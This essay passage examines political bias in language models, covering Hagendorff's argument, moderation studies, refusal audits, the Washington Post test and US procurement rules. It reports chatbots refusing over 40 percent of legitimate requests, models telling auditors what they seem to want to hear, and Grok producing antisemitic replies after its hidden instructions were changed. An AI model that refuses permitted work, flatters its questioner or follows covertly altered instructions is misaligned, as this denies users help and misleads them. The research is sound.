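*D* is 1 if the post comes from the other side and 0 otherwise, *T* is 1 if it is toxic and 0 otherwise, and *ε* is a random number between −1 and 1. *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how much readers mind the other side's politics compared with toxicity. Readers like a post when *U* is at least 0 and dislike it when *U* is −½ or lower. People decide whether to post based partly on the reactions they expect. Those reactions matter more when each post reaches more readers, which happens when fewer posts compete.

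Suppose the majority has 60 percent of users, *α* is 0.5, and a dislike discourages an author as much as a like encourages one. Readers from an author's own side like a civil post half the time and dislike it a quarter of the time, for a net reaction of +0.25. Readers from the other side do the reverse, for a net reaction of −0.25. A civil author in the majority therefore expects an average reaction of 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = +0.05, and one in the minority expects −0.05.

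When the platform removes toxic posts, the remaining posts reach more people, which strengthens the reaction posters expect, whether good or bad. Civil members of the majority then post more and civil members of the minority post less, though none of them broke a rule. With a 60 percent majority, this split occurs when *α* is between about 0.42 and 0.63. Below that range both groups post more, and above it both post less.

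The effect can be small. If 30 percent of users are toxic and they are split equally between the sides, the equations imply that removing every toxic post lowers the share of civil minority users who post from 48.7 to 48.4 percent. In an extreme case, with an 80 percent majority and readers who care only about which side a post comes from, the share falls from 35.8 to 32.2 percent.

Bao and Liu's second result is that stricter moderation always widens the welfare gap between majority and minority readers, assuming each side has the same number of toxic users. This holds for any size of majority and any degree of dislike for the other side. Both groups benefit from seeing less abuse, but the majority writes a larger share of the posts that remain. Subtraction explains part of this shift. If a platform has 60 posts from one side and 40 from the other, and 15 on each side are toxic, removing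 the toxic posts leaves 45 and 25, which raises the majority's share from 60 to 64 percent.

These results mean that a gap shows neither that the losing side behaved worse nor that the rule was biased. They don't carry over directly to language models, since the minority in the model falls silent because it expects hostile reactions, and a persona played by a language model has no audience to fear. The minority is also just whichever side has fewer users on the platform, so the results don't predict that the right will lose.

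Bao and Liu also assume that the platform can recognise toxicity without regard to politics. They warn that when users flag posts, dominant groups may label some as toxic for being unpopular. Annotators who rate a model's answers could make the same mistake, and the model would then learn a different rule from the one the developer wrote.

### Hagendorff's argument that aligned models must lean left

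Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart makes the strong defence in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, a short preprint from July 2025.

1. Developers train aligned models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Harmlessness and honesty are moral standards, which in practice mean avoiding harm, treating groups fairly, including people and respecting evidence.
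3. Left-leaning people and governments tend to do better by these standards than right-leaning ones.
4. Right-wing ideologies often conflict with the standards, and developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives would add, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
5. So a model that meets the standards must lean left.
6. Models ought to meet the standards, since genuine neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm.
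7. So the lean is no defect, and researchers who treat it as one are arguing against alignment.

Hagendorff grants that harm rules are not politically neutral. He says that alignment objectives contain assumptions about what is harmful, helpful and honest, and that these assumptions match liberal moral principles. He disagrees with the critics about whether this tilt is bad.

The argument has two conclusions, that the lean is inevitable and that it is acceptable, and either could be true without the other. Hagendorff discusses the lean of a model's own answers but not a model asked to write as another person, so using his argument to defend softening a persona's opinion extends it beyond the case he made.

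### Voters, governments and single propositions

Hagendorff cites research in which left-leaning people score higher on openness and reflective thinking, while right-leaning people show more cognitive rigidity and more Machiavellianism, a tendency to be cynical and manipulative. He also cites findings that left-led governments spend less on the military, spend more on schools and reduce inequality, and that in the United States people live longer under them. He adds that a country becomes more likely to start an international conflict when power passes from left to right.

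Even if all of this is right, it tells us very little about a particular proposition. The effects of cutting visas by three quarters on migrants, employers, wages and public services do not depend on how open the cut's supporters are on average. A reflective person and a rigid one can hold the same view, and it would be odd to suppress it only when the rigid one expresses it.

Government records are more relevant because they at least concern consequences. But governments adopt many policies at once, so a good record on life expectancy doesn't show that every policy was good. None of the outcomes Hagendorff lists is about immigration. One of them, spending per pupil, is a cost that counts as a benefit only if children learn more as a result. Hagendorff himself says that the evidence lacks universal patterns and that the link between Republican dominance and carbon emissions has only tentative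 support.

By the same reasoning, if a left-wing government had jailed its opponents and wrecked the economy, a developer in that country could cite its record as a reason to suppress moderate left-wing proposals. Few people who like Hagendorff's conclusion would accept that argument.

He could reply that he meant these averages only to explain why a model trained on certain values resembles one side, not to justify suppressing any single statement. That is a fair reading, since he calls the resemblance "unsurprising". But if so, the averages can't justify sanitizing the restrictionist.

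### Two meanings of "harmless"

The argument conflates a model avoiding harm with a policy reducing it. A reply is harmless if it doesn't abuse anyone or help someone do damage, while a policy reduces harm if fewer people suffer once a government adopts it. A model can write a competent case for higher military spending without harming anybody, even if that spending would be a mistake.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which Hagendorff cites for the harmless, helpful and honest ideal, describes a set of harmlessness data for which crowdworkers compared two replies from a model and picked the *more harmful* one. Their task did not include estimating a policy's effect on life expectancy. The data also contained little information about what an excellent reply to a difficult request looks like, and the resulting models put too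 much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. The paper proposes having crowdworkers choose the best reply instead, so that models learn subtler responses than refusal.

An example from OpenAI's Model Spec shows the difference between the two meanings. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first demanding an ethical justification. Tobacco is one of the clearest examples of a harmful product, so if "harmless" meant "reduces harm in society", the model would have to object. OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality".

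The two meanings may still be connected in practice. Crowdworkers may have judged right-wing replies more harmful because they disliked the politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites earlier research in which training on human feedback moved models' opinions towards those of liberal and higher-income people, and calls this training the likely source of the lean. But then the lean depends on who did the rating, and a developer could change it by hiring different people, whereas Hagendorff's argument requires it to follow from harmlessness itself.

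The part of his argument about honesty relies on Fulay and colleagues, who found that reward models trained for truthfulness leaned left. That lean doesn't show that the statements the models scored higher were truer.

Hagendorff's claim that conservative values are missing is only partly right. Developers don't tell models to honour tradition, but Anthropic's policy forbids using Claude to break the law, interfere with military bases or produce erotic chats, and a conservative might recognise something of authority and sanctity in those rules. Hagendorff also counts free speech among the conservative values that developers neglect, but OpenAI now says it will impose rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary.

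### Left-coded positions that the same rules catch

If harm rules required a left lean, they should leave left-coded positions mostly unrestricted, which Anthropic's text does not do. The examples below are invented, and most people on either side would reject most of them.

| What the policy forbids people to promote or do | Right-coded example | Left-coded example |
|---|---|---|
| Violence against people or property | Urging vigilantes to attack migrants at the border | Urging activists to burn down a developer's building site |
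| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Sabotaging a power grid to bring on a race war | Sabotaging an airport to stop carbon emissions |
| Disruption of electoral or civic processes | Storming a building to stop the certification of a left-wing victory | Storming a building to stop the certification of a right-wing victory |
| Discrimination by protected attribute | Refusing to employ Muslims | Reserving jobs for one race to make up for past injustice |
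| Celebrating the suffering of individuals | Rejoicing when a migrant drowns | Rejoicing when someone murders an insurance executive |

Some readers will object to the entry on reserved jobs, saying that correcting an injustice isn't discrimination. Others will say that reserving jobs plainly is discrimination, since it treats people differently by race. The text leaves this unclear, so whoever enforces the rule has to decide. Hunting raises a similar problem on the other political side. Read literally, the ban on promoting violence against animals would cover hunting, though Anthropic probably doesn't intend that.

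As written, these rules don't require a model to lean left. They forbid the violent and abusive extremes of both sides, leave ordinary policy preferences alone, and contain some terms that could favour either side depending on who reads them. The modest defence gains support if a model refuses the right-hand and left-hand examples equally, but the written rules can't explain why a model would refuse only one set.

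### Whether the lean is inevitable

Hagendorff admits that many studies of political bias use poor methods, but thinks the left lean must be real because so many of them find it. He has reasonable grounds for this. A report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, examined models' policy recommendations, measured their sentiment towards public figures, gave them political tests and compared their language with that of members of Congress. All four methods showed a left lean in most chatbots. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, all six models scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test when the prompt gave no clue about the asker, with averages from −1.23 to −0.42 on a scale from −2 to 2.

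The word "must" is much harder to defend. In that audit, the models that leaned furthest left also tended to move furthest right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80, although the sample was only six models. If harmlessness required left-wing answers, it would presumably require them whoever was asking. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors at Stanford, in which a small prompt change made many models take a more neutral stance that more users trusted. To argue that the change made those models less aligned, Hagendorff would need evidence that they also became more abusive or less truthful, and he offers none.

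The lean also varies with the task. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* tested models on Swiss politics and found them left-leaning on abstract questions but centrist on concrete policy decisions. It also cites earlier work in which models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gave an instruction-trained model 84 open prompts, and every answer was balanced, covering several perspectives. It argues that most tests miss this balance because they force a model to pick a side. That can't fully explain the lean, since three of the Manhattan Institute's four methods didn't use political-orientation tests. But the result still counts against the view that alignment makes balanced answers impossible.

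Hagendorff's remaining argument is that neutrality is neither feasible nor desirable. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* also calls true neutrality impossible in theory and in practice, but proposes ways to approximate it. Hagendorff allows that approximation may be possible. If it is, a developer can try to reduce a model's political lean without believing in perfect neutrality. A model can also voice a political view without ignoring harm, for example by stating the case for fewer visas while refusing to call anyone a parasite.

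No published reply to Hagendorff's paper seems to exist. The closest is a passage in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector. Among criticisms of bias research, it mentions the argument that left-wing bias comes with training models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and so needs no mitigation. This matches Hagendorff's position, and *MÖVE* doesn't dispute it. The benchmark checks answers against the values of the German constitution rather than attributing them to particular parties. This gives officials a standard that isn't tied to one party, but it doesn't settle policy questions such as how many visas to issue.

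### Who defines the values

A more basic disagreement comes from within alignment research. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment methods have no inherent political leaning. The same technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can stop it from discussing a massacre. What the model suppresses depends on who defines the "intentions and values" it should follow.

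Their clearest evidence comes from China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Their evidence also includes Grok, whose answers shifted after Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" ones he disagreed with, apparently through changes to the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. After receiving one such instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", Grok gave antisemitic replies and praised Hitler.

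Given these cases, whether aligned models must lean left depends on what Hagendorff means by "aligned". If he means trained to follow the values a developer has selected, the models needn't lean left, because a developer can select other values. If he means trained to follow his particular reading of harm and fairness, they do lean left, but only because the definition includes the lean. A conservative could accept this second claim and ask for a differently trained model.

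Ball and Hackemann want people to recognise misuse of alignment research, but they don't want the research to stop. Under their test, an application counts as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information. It also counts if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can neither see the decisions nor challenge them.

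The test works well on the cases it was designed for. A state that makes models refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre is denying people information about their own history. An owner who adjusts a widely used model to favour his personal opinions meets the second condition, at least if users can't see what he did.

The human-rights condition is hard to apply to a welder who wants immigration halved. A critic can say that a model restricts his expression when it softens his view, while a developer can answer that he remains free to publish it anywhere else. Ball and Hackemann concede that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and that anyone's judgement of such cases, even a scientist's, will reflect their own background. They also note that American law might protect a private company that manipulates its model, so the legal position is unclear.

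The private-interest condition is too vague to identify misuse. A company that softens immigration views to avoid bad publicity is serving its own interest, and users usually can't tell. But the same company might sincerely believe that it is protecting immigrants from abuse. The condition covers nearly every undisclosed adjustment if read broadly, but hardly any ordinary left-right dispute if read narrowly. Publishing the rules would partly address the complaint about visibility, but users would still need a way to check whether the model follows them.

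Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model can be fully neutral, so they recommend competition between models, independent audits and better tests of political bias. Competition helps a reader who can compare several chatbots, but it helps less when a researcher uses one model to write both the restrictionist's and the expansionist's answers, because the values of that model's developer will affect every answer in the dataset.

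## The bias charge made by critics of "woke AI"

Critics of "woke AI" say that the values developers build into their models are political, and that talk of safety hides this. Hardly anyone objects to preventing harm, so if a company's definition of harm includes whatever progressives find offensive, its political choices look like protection and people who complain seem to want more harm. An article in UnHerd (2022) made this argument three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The writer accepted limits on threats and on sexual content involving minors, but objected that people had often used definitions of "hate" to censor opinions, and even facts, that conflict with progressive ideology.

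The charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and critics can test it from outside the company with pairs of prompts that differ only in the group or party named. If the model's verdict changes between the two, either the prompts differ in how much harm they do, or the rule serves some purpose besides preventing harm. A developer who wants to answer the critics has to identify the difference in harm.

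### Three complaints under one word

The word "bias" covers three complaints in this debate. A model may lean left in its own answers, for instance by favouring more immigration when asked for its view. It may refuse to write one side's arguments, such as a speech for restricting immigration, while agreeing to write the other side's. Or it may protect some groups more than others, blocking an insult to immigrants but allowing the same insult to people who oppose immigration.

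A model can have a political lean without suppressing any position. One that prefers open borders, for example, might still make a good case for closing them. David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political quizzes for *Danger in the Machine* (2023), and 14 placed it on the left. But a quiz only scores the questions a model answers, so these results can't show what it refuses to write. Refusals don't prove a lean either. When researchers for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, which withholds left-wing and right-wing answers alike.

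### Insults aimed at different groups

Rozado also tested how OpenAI protected different groups. The company's filter scored text for hate, and developers building on its models could use the score to block messages, warn users or close accounts. In January 2023 Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 hostile sentences, and ran the whole set once for each group, changing only the group's name. Adjective lists of other lengths, from 26 to 820, gave similar results.

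Sentences about women scored higher for hate than the same sentences about men. Sentences about liberals scored higher than those about conservatives, and sentences about Democrats scored higher than those about Republicans. In the full ranking, disabled people, black people and gay people came near the top, while Republicans and wealthy people came last.

In Rozado's statistics, whether a sentence named men or women accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in scores, the choice among eight ideological labels for about 7 percent, and the choice among four party labels for about 2 percent. The rest comes from the adjective and the template. The left-wing label scored higher in each matching pair, such as "leftists" and "rightists", but the 7 percent isn't purely a left-right difference, because "right-wing people" scored higher than "leftists". These are average scores, so they don't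 show how many more sentences the filter would have blocked.

A defender can object that rules on hateful content tend to leave out political opinion, so a filter that follows them should react more strongly to an insult to Muslims than to one aimed at Republicans. This explains why political labels ranked low overall. It doesn't explain the gap between liberals and conservatives, since a rule that leaves out politics gives no reason to prefer either. It also doesn't explain the gap between women and men, because a rule about gender covers both. If the developer thinks hostile generalisations about women do more damage, they should write that into the rule.

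Rozado thinks the filter mostly favoured groups that the left regards as disadvantaged, but he reports exceptions. It gave little protection to the elderly, the poor or people with little schooling. It also favoured liberals and Democrats, whom few people regard as disadvantaged.

The gaps may be an accident of the filter's training data, which would explain the unequal treatment but not excuse it. UnHerd quotes a technical paper in which OpenAI's developers describe making artificial training sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", with either a demographic group or a random object as the subject. Rozado's test sentences were very similar. If the developers used some groups as the subject more often than others, the filter could have learned to react to those groups' names without anyone deciding to protect liberals more than conservatives.

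The filter Rozado tested is long out of date, but later systems have the same general problem. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the Annenberg School for Communication compared seven of them, including OpenAI's and Mistral's dedicated moderation tools and general models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. According to the school, the systems often disagreed about whether identical hate speech was harmful, and the inconsistencies were especially large across demographic groups. Systems that disagree this much are unlikely to be applying one shared progressive ranking. The comparison doesn't show whether any of them still scores insults to liberals higher than insults to conservatives.

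More flagging doesn't always benefit the group, either. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) audits five systems for the risk of suppressing stories related to people's demographic backgrounds. A filter that is highly sensitive to the word "Muslims" may block abuse of Muslims, but also a Muslim novelist's account of being abused.

### Arguments for one side

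The complaint about one-sided refusals comes from a different source, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, published in early 2024 by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank based at Vanderbilt University. The report examined the policies of six chatbots and tested how they handled controversial requests. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, gives the number of prompts as 268. The prompts dealt with what the think tank calls "soft" hate speech, meaning statements that may cause pain to members of a group but are not intended to harm and don't count as incitement under international human rights law. A typical prompt asked for the main arguments people use to defend a position, such as excluding transgender women from women's sports, without asking the chatbot to agree.

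The chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts. The report adds that they were generally willing to support one side of an argument but not the other, though it bases this on what it calls "anecdotal evidence".

Only the second finding concerns political bias. A refusal rate of 40 percent shows that the chatbots were overcautious, but a researcher would need refusal rates for matched pairs of requests to show that they were unfair, and the report offers only examples. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* measured refusals for both sides in the same year and found a gap of only six points between conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning requests, though it used a different kind of request.

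Even so, the examples fit a nonpartisan worry. FIRE calls the developers' attitude "Preemptive Safetyism", meaning that they treat some speech as inherently harmful and block it before it exists. The topics it lists from the 2024 test include the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who work at the think tank, complain that the companies' policies fall short of United Nations standards on free expression and that chatbots often censor topics their makers consider controversial.

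Later tests found that models refused less often. The think tank's 2025 follow-up, *That Violates My Policies*, covered eight chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt says in The Future of Free Speech's announcement that some models are "starting to engage instead of evade", although the rules behind the change remain vague. He also thinks arguments about partisan bias miss the larger question of whether AI gives people access to competing views. In a paired test that Anthropic ran on several companies' models, none refused more than 9 percent of requests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*.

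The refusals that remain may not follow a left-right pattern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested models with requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and compared refusal rates by country. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that models may be spreading some governments' speech restrictions to users elsewhere. A restrictionist and an expansionist who both wanted to mock the same ruler could get the same refusal.

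### The Washington Post test

In 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent. The figure was 50 percent for Arya, a model from the right-wing platform Gab, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for xAI's Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

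*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a detailed criticism posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the newspaper had told the models to write at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. Thirty words hardly leave room for one argument, and the word "essay" may suggest a piece that argues for one side. The critic repeated the experiment, removing these conditions step by step.

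| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the *Post* reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the added instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

With the *Post*'s full instructions, the critic got a similar result for GPT-5.5 and 38.0 percent for Claude, so the steep fall in the table isn't due to a failure to reproduce the original result.

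The newspaper counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer to the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, although most Republicans would say no. For the last row, the critic kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. On these, GPT-5.5 gave both sides' arguments 81.1 percent of the time.

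People who believe the charge can defend the conquest question as a test of whether a model will argue for an unpopular position. Gemini did offer an argument for expansion, that it could strengthen the economy. But a test with that purpose should include unpopular left-wing positions too, such as abolishing private property. It can't also measure how fairly a model treats ordinary conservatives.

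The critic's own analysis still found a left-wing lean. A commenter on the post objected that a model might mention both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy. The critic had tested for this by having two newer AI models rescore the answers more strictly. They found that 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, though only 21.1 percent failed to treat right-leaning arguments seriously. For Claude, 29.5 percent showed such a preference and none failed to treat right-leaning arguments seriously. The two scorers came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models they were judging, but the critic also checked samples by hand, and one scorer's labels matched the newspaper's own in 178 of 180 cases. So the format explains much of the newspaper's headline figure but not the direction of the lean.

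This objection to test formats is older than the *Post*'s experiment. Willison, in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, recounts Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2023 criticism of a widely shared paper. Its researchers had tested an older model instead of ChatGPT and made it choose among four degrees of agreement, whereas open questions were far more likely to get an unbiased answer. Harrison reports that Andrew Hall, whose team put 30 questions to 24 models, similarly says that quizzes don't resemble how people use these tools.

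Conservative critics say that plain questions also produce slanted replies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction, and the company's own test found that it stayed largely neutral except when prompts were emotionally charged. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, replied that its own prompts were entirely neutral. One asked whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown. That question isn't emotionally charged, but the prompt told ChatGPT to answer in one word and explain afterwards, which leaves even less room for a balanced answer than a 30-word limit does.

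The *Post* test is mainly relevant to the complaint about models' own answers. GPT-5.5 left out right-leaning arguments when nobody had specifically asked for them, and it might have written them on request. The omission could still mislead a reader who doesn't know to ask for them.

### Whether developers chose the lean

Developers can reply that the lean comes from the data. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics because of the training data available on the internet. It said it aimed to remove this bias and have Llama present both sides of contentious issues. The Decoder notes that xAI founder Elon Musk has promoted Grok as "truth-seeking" and anti-"woke". Neither aim guarantees balanced answers. Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's paired test, with 66 percent for even-handedness, and Grok 4.3 gave more left-only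 answers than right-only ones in the *Post* test.

The failure of Grok and Arya to avoid a left-leaning bias weakens critics' claim that the politics of Silicon Valley staff are to blame. If companies that advertise against "woke" AI still get a left-leaning model, the bias probably comes from something they share with their competitors. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output.

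Critics can point to Rozado, who trained a GPT-3.5 model on 354 short right-leaning answers and 224 long ones, using another model to enlarge the set by rewording the questions. The computing cost less than $300, and the resulting RightWingGPT consistently gave right-leaning answers on political tests it hadn't seen in training. If changing a model's politics is that cheap, a developer that leaves a lean in place has at least decided to tolerate it. Arya's results suggest that changing the politics of a general-purpose product is harder, or that quizzes and short essays measure different things. Musk's company seems able to adjust Grok's position on single topics, since Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matches Musk's own. The Decoder reads this as a sign of deliberate intervention.

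The LessWrong critic offers several innocent explanations for the lean, including deference to expert consensus and a worldwide audience for whom public health insurance is uncontroversial. Another of these explanations supports the critics of "woke AI" more than it rebuts them. Companies train models hard to avoid bigotry because a racist chatbot is a commercial disaster. The most recognisable bigotry on the internet comes from the far right, often alongside links to mainstream conservative sites, so a model may learn to avoid ordinary conservative positions because they appear near bigoted text.

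This explanation is speculative, but if it's right, nobody intended to silence the restrictionist. The model learned to avoid "parasites" and now also avoids "Cut visas by three quarters", although only the first is hostile to anyone. That is unequal treatment, judged by the developer's own rule, so the critics would be right about the behaviour even if they were wrong about the motive.

### The executive order

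Donald Trump turned the charge into purchasing policy on July 23, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- *Truth-seeking*: a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
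- *Ideological neutrality*: a model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", which stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order's exceptions make it milder than its title suggests. A vendor can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A model doesn't break the rule by writing as a restrictionist when a user asks it to. The ban on intentional judgements doesn't seem to cover an accidental lean. The order also applies only to models the government buys, and its preamble says the government should hesitate to regulate the private market.

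Trump's order cites three incidents, illustrating different complaints. An image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers, which is inaccurate. Another model declined to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, which is a real matched pair. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. That moral judgement is strange, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse to argue the opposite.

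Russell Vought (2025), who directs the Office of Management and Budget, gave agencies their instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report outputs that break the principles. For some uses, they may also ask what kinds of output the safety filters restrict and how the model performs on pairs of political prompts. That information would help a buyer investigate one-sided refusals as well as a political lean. Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to change their procurement rules, and his memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

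Agencies have since begun to write the principles into contracts. Under a clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. This covers unintentional bias, which the president's wording may not. Contractors must test for bias and correct it at their own expense or risk losing payment. Read literally, the clause would also forbid a model to disfavour the view that vaccines cause autism, even though the truth-seeking principle requires the model to disfavour it.

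The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued its own contract clause for language models on September 28, 2026. The clause took effect on October 19 and deals mainly with protecting government data, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. The agency issued it before formal rulemaking and took in some public comments, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

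The Pentagon followed with guidance in October, which Harper (2026) reported on October 23 in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials may adapt the wording to each purchase, but compliance with the order is mandatory. In late October 2026, the order was in force and agencies were still writing it into contracts.

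### Whether the order takes a side

Opponents say that an order against ideology shouldn't single out one. Trump's order calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no right-wing counterpart. It describes DEI as including the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some claims involving these concepts are testable, such as the claim that lenders reject black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. A model that assumed the answer without evidence would violate the truth-seeking principle. Trump didn't help his case by attacking "woke Marxist lunacy" at the signing, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

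The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies that want contracts must satisfy an agency's definition of truth and neutrality.

Supporters have reasonable answers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents DEI as a cause of inaccuracy, and the image of a black Founding Father was inaccurate regardless of one's view of diversity policy. The order uses DEI as an example of a dogma, and its ban on partisan judgements would also cover a conservative dogma. Vought removed the DEI example, and the Energy Department's clause protects every party. A government may also choose what it buys, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers.

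These answers work better for the later contract language than for Trump's text. An even-handed clause can still produce one-sided results if officials complain only about left-wing outputs. The order that gives them authority also directs them to which outputs to look for first. The critics' own test would show whether this happens. If Grok's one-sided answer on trans rights and a one-sided answer in the other direction both reached a federal agency, a neutral rule would require a notice for each.

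## Value judgements inside definitions of harm

On one view, uneven suppression can be both bias and harm avoidance, though developers and their critics usually argue as if it had to be one or the other. Before a developer can avoid harm, somebody has to decide what harm is, whose harm matters and how strong the evidence for it must be, and the left and the right tend to decide these things differently. A developer can therefore apply its harm rule sincerely and consistently and still take a side.

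Hagendorff similarly concedes that alignment objectives contain liberal assumptions about harm, though he defends those assumptions. One can agree that the objectives contain them without accepting his defence. Their presence also doesn't make every part of a harm rule political, since almost anyone would call "They're parasites" an attack when it is said about immigrants.

### Harm, offence and widening concepts

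The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an influential account of the difference between harm and offence in the 1980s, in *Harm to Others* and *Offense to Others*. He was asking what a state may punish, but his distinction is useful here too. In his sense, someone harms you if they set back your interests and wrong you in doing so. Your interests are the things you have a stake in, such as your health, income and reputation. Someone offends you if they wrongfully put you in an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust or shame, which may pass without setting back your interests.

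Feinberg counts a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it also wrongs them. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop has suffered a setback, but nobody has wronged him, so Feinberg wouldn't count it as harm. A visa cut would set back the interests of people who hoped to come, but whether it would wrong them depends on whether they had a right to come, which restrictionists and expansionists disagree about. The same problem arises for a worker whose pay falls when immigration rises. A developer who labels either a visa cut or an increase in immigration harmful, in Feinberg's sense, has already taken a side on the political question, perhaps without noticing.

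Feinberg thought a state could sometimes restrict offensive behaviour, after weighing how bad the offence was and how easily people could avoid it against the value of the behaviour. But he held that the offensiveness of an opinion could never justify suppressing it, although the manner of expressing it sometimes could. By that standard, a model that deletes "parasites" is changing how an opinion is expressed, while one that deletes the visa cut is suppressing the opinion itself. A company doesn't have to follow Feinberg and may decide that its product shouldn't offend people, but it should then describe the rule as one against offence so that users can judge it on that basis.

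Even people who accept Feinberg's distinction have to use words like "abuse" and "prejudice", whose meanings have widened. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) traced this change in psychologists' use of six concepts: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Each spread outwards to new kinds of case and downwards to milder ones. In the 1970s, according to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The concept later spread outwards to include workplace behaviour, shunning and online abuse, and downwards to include acts that are unintentional, happen only once or target someone more powerful.

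The widening of "prejudice" matters most for political speech. In The Conversation's *The trouble with microaggressions*, Haslam says the word originally meant only overt hostility towards a group but now also covers subtler attitudes. Microaggressions are usually understood as subtle forms of prejudice, and he mentions one source that includes among them a white person's expressing a belief in meritocratic hiring. For many people, that belief is a political principle. Annotators who have learned the wider meaning could apply a rule against prejudice to that belief, even though the company has not changed the rule's wording.

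The psychologist Jonathan Haidt claimed in *Why Concepts Creep to the Left* (2016) that the widening has mainly affected concepts on a left-liberal moral agenda. If he is right, the widening is a source of political unevenness in any rule that uses these words, but that doesn't make the wider meanings wrong. Adults presumably suffered from bullying at work before psychologists used the word for it. Cikara agrees in *Concept Expansion as a Source of Empowerment* that the concepts have expanded and, as the title indicates, sees a benefit in it.

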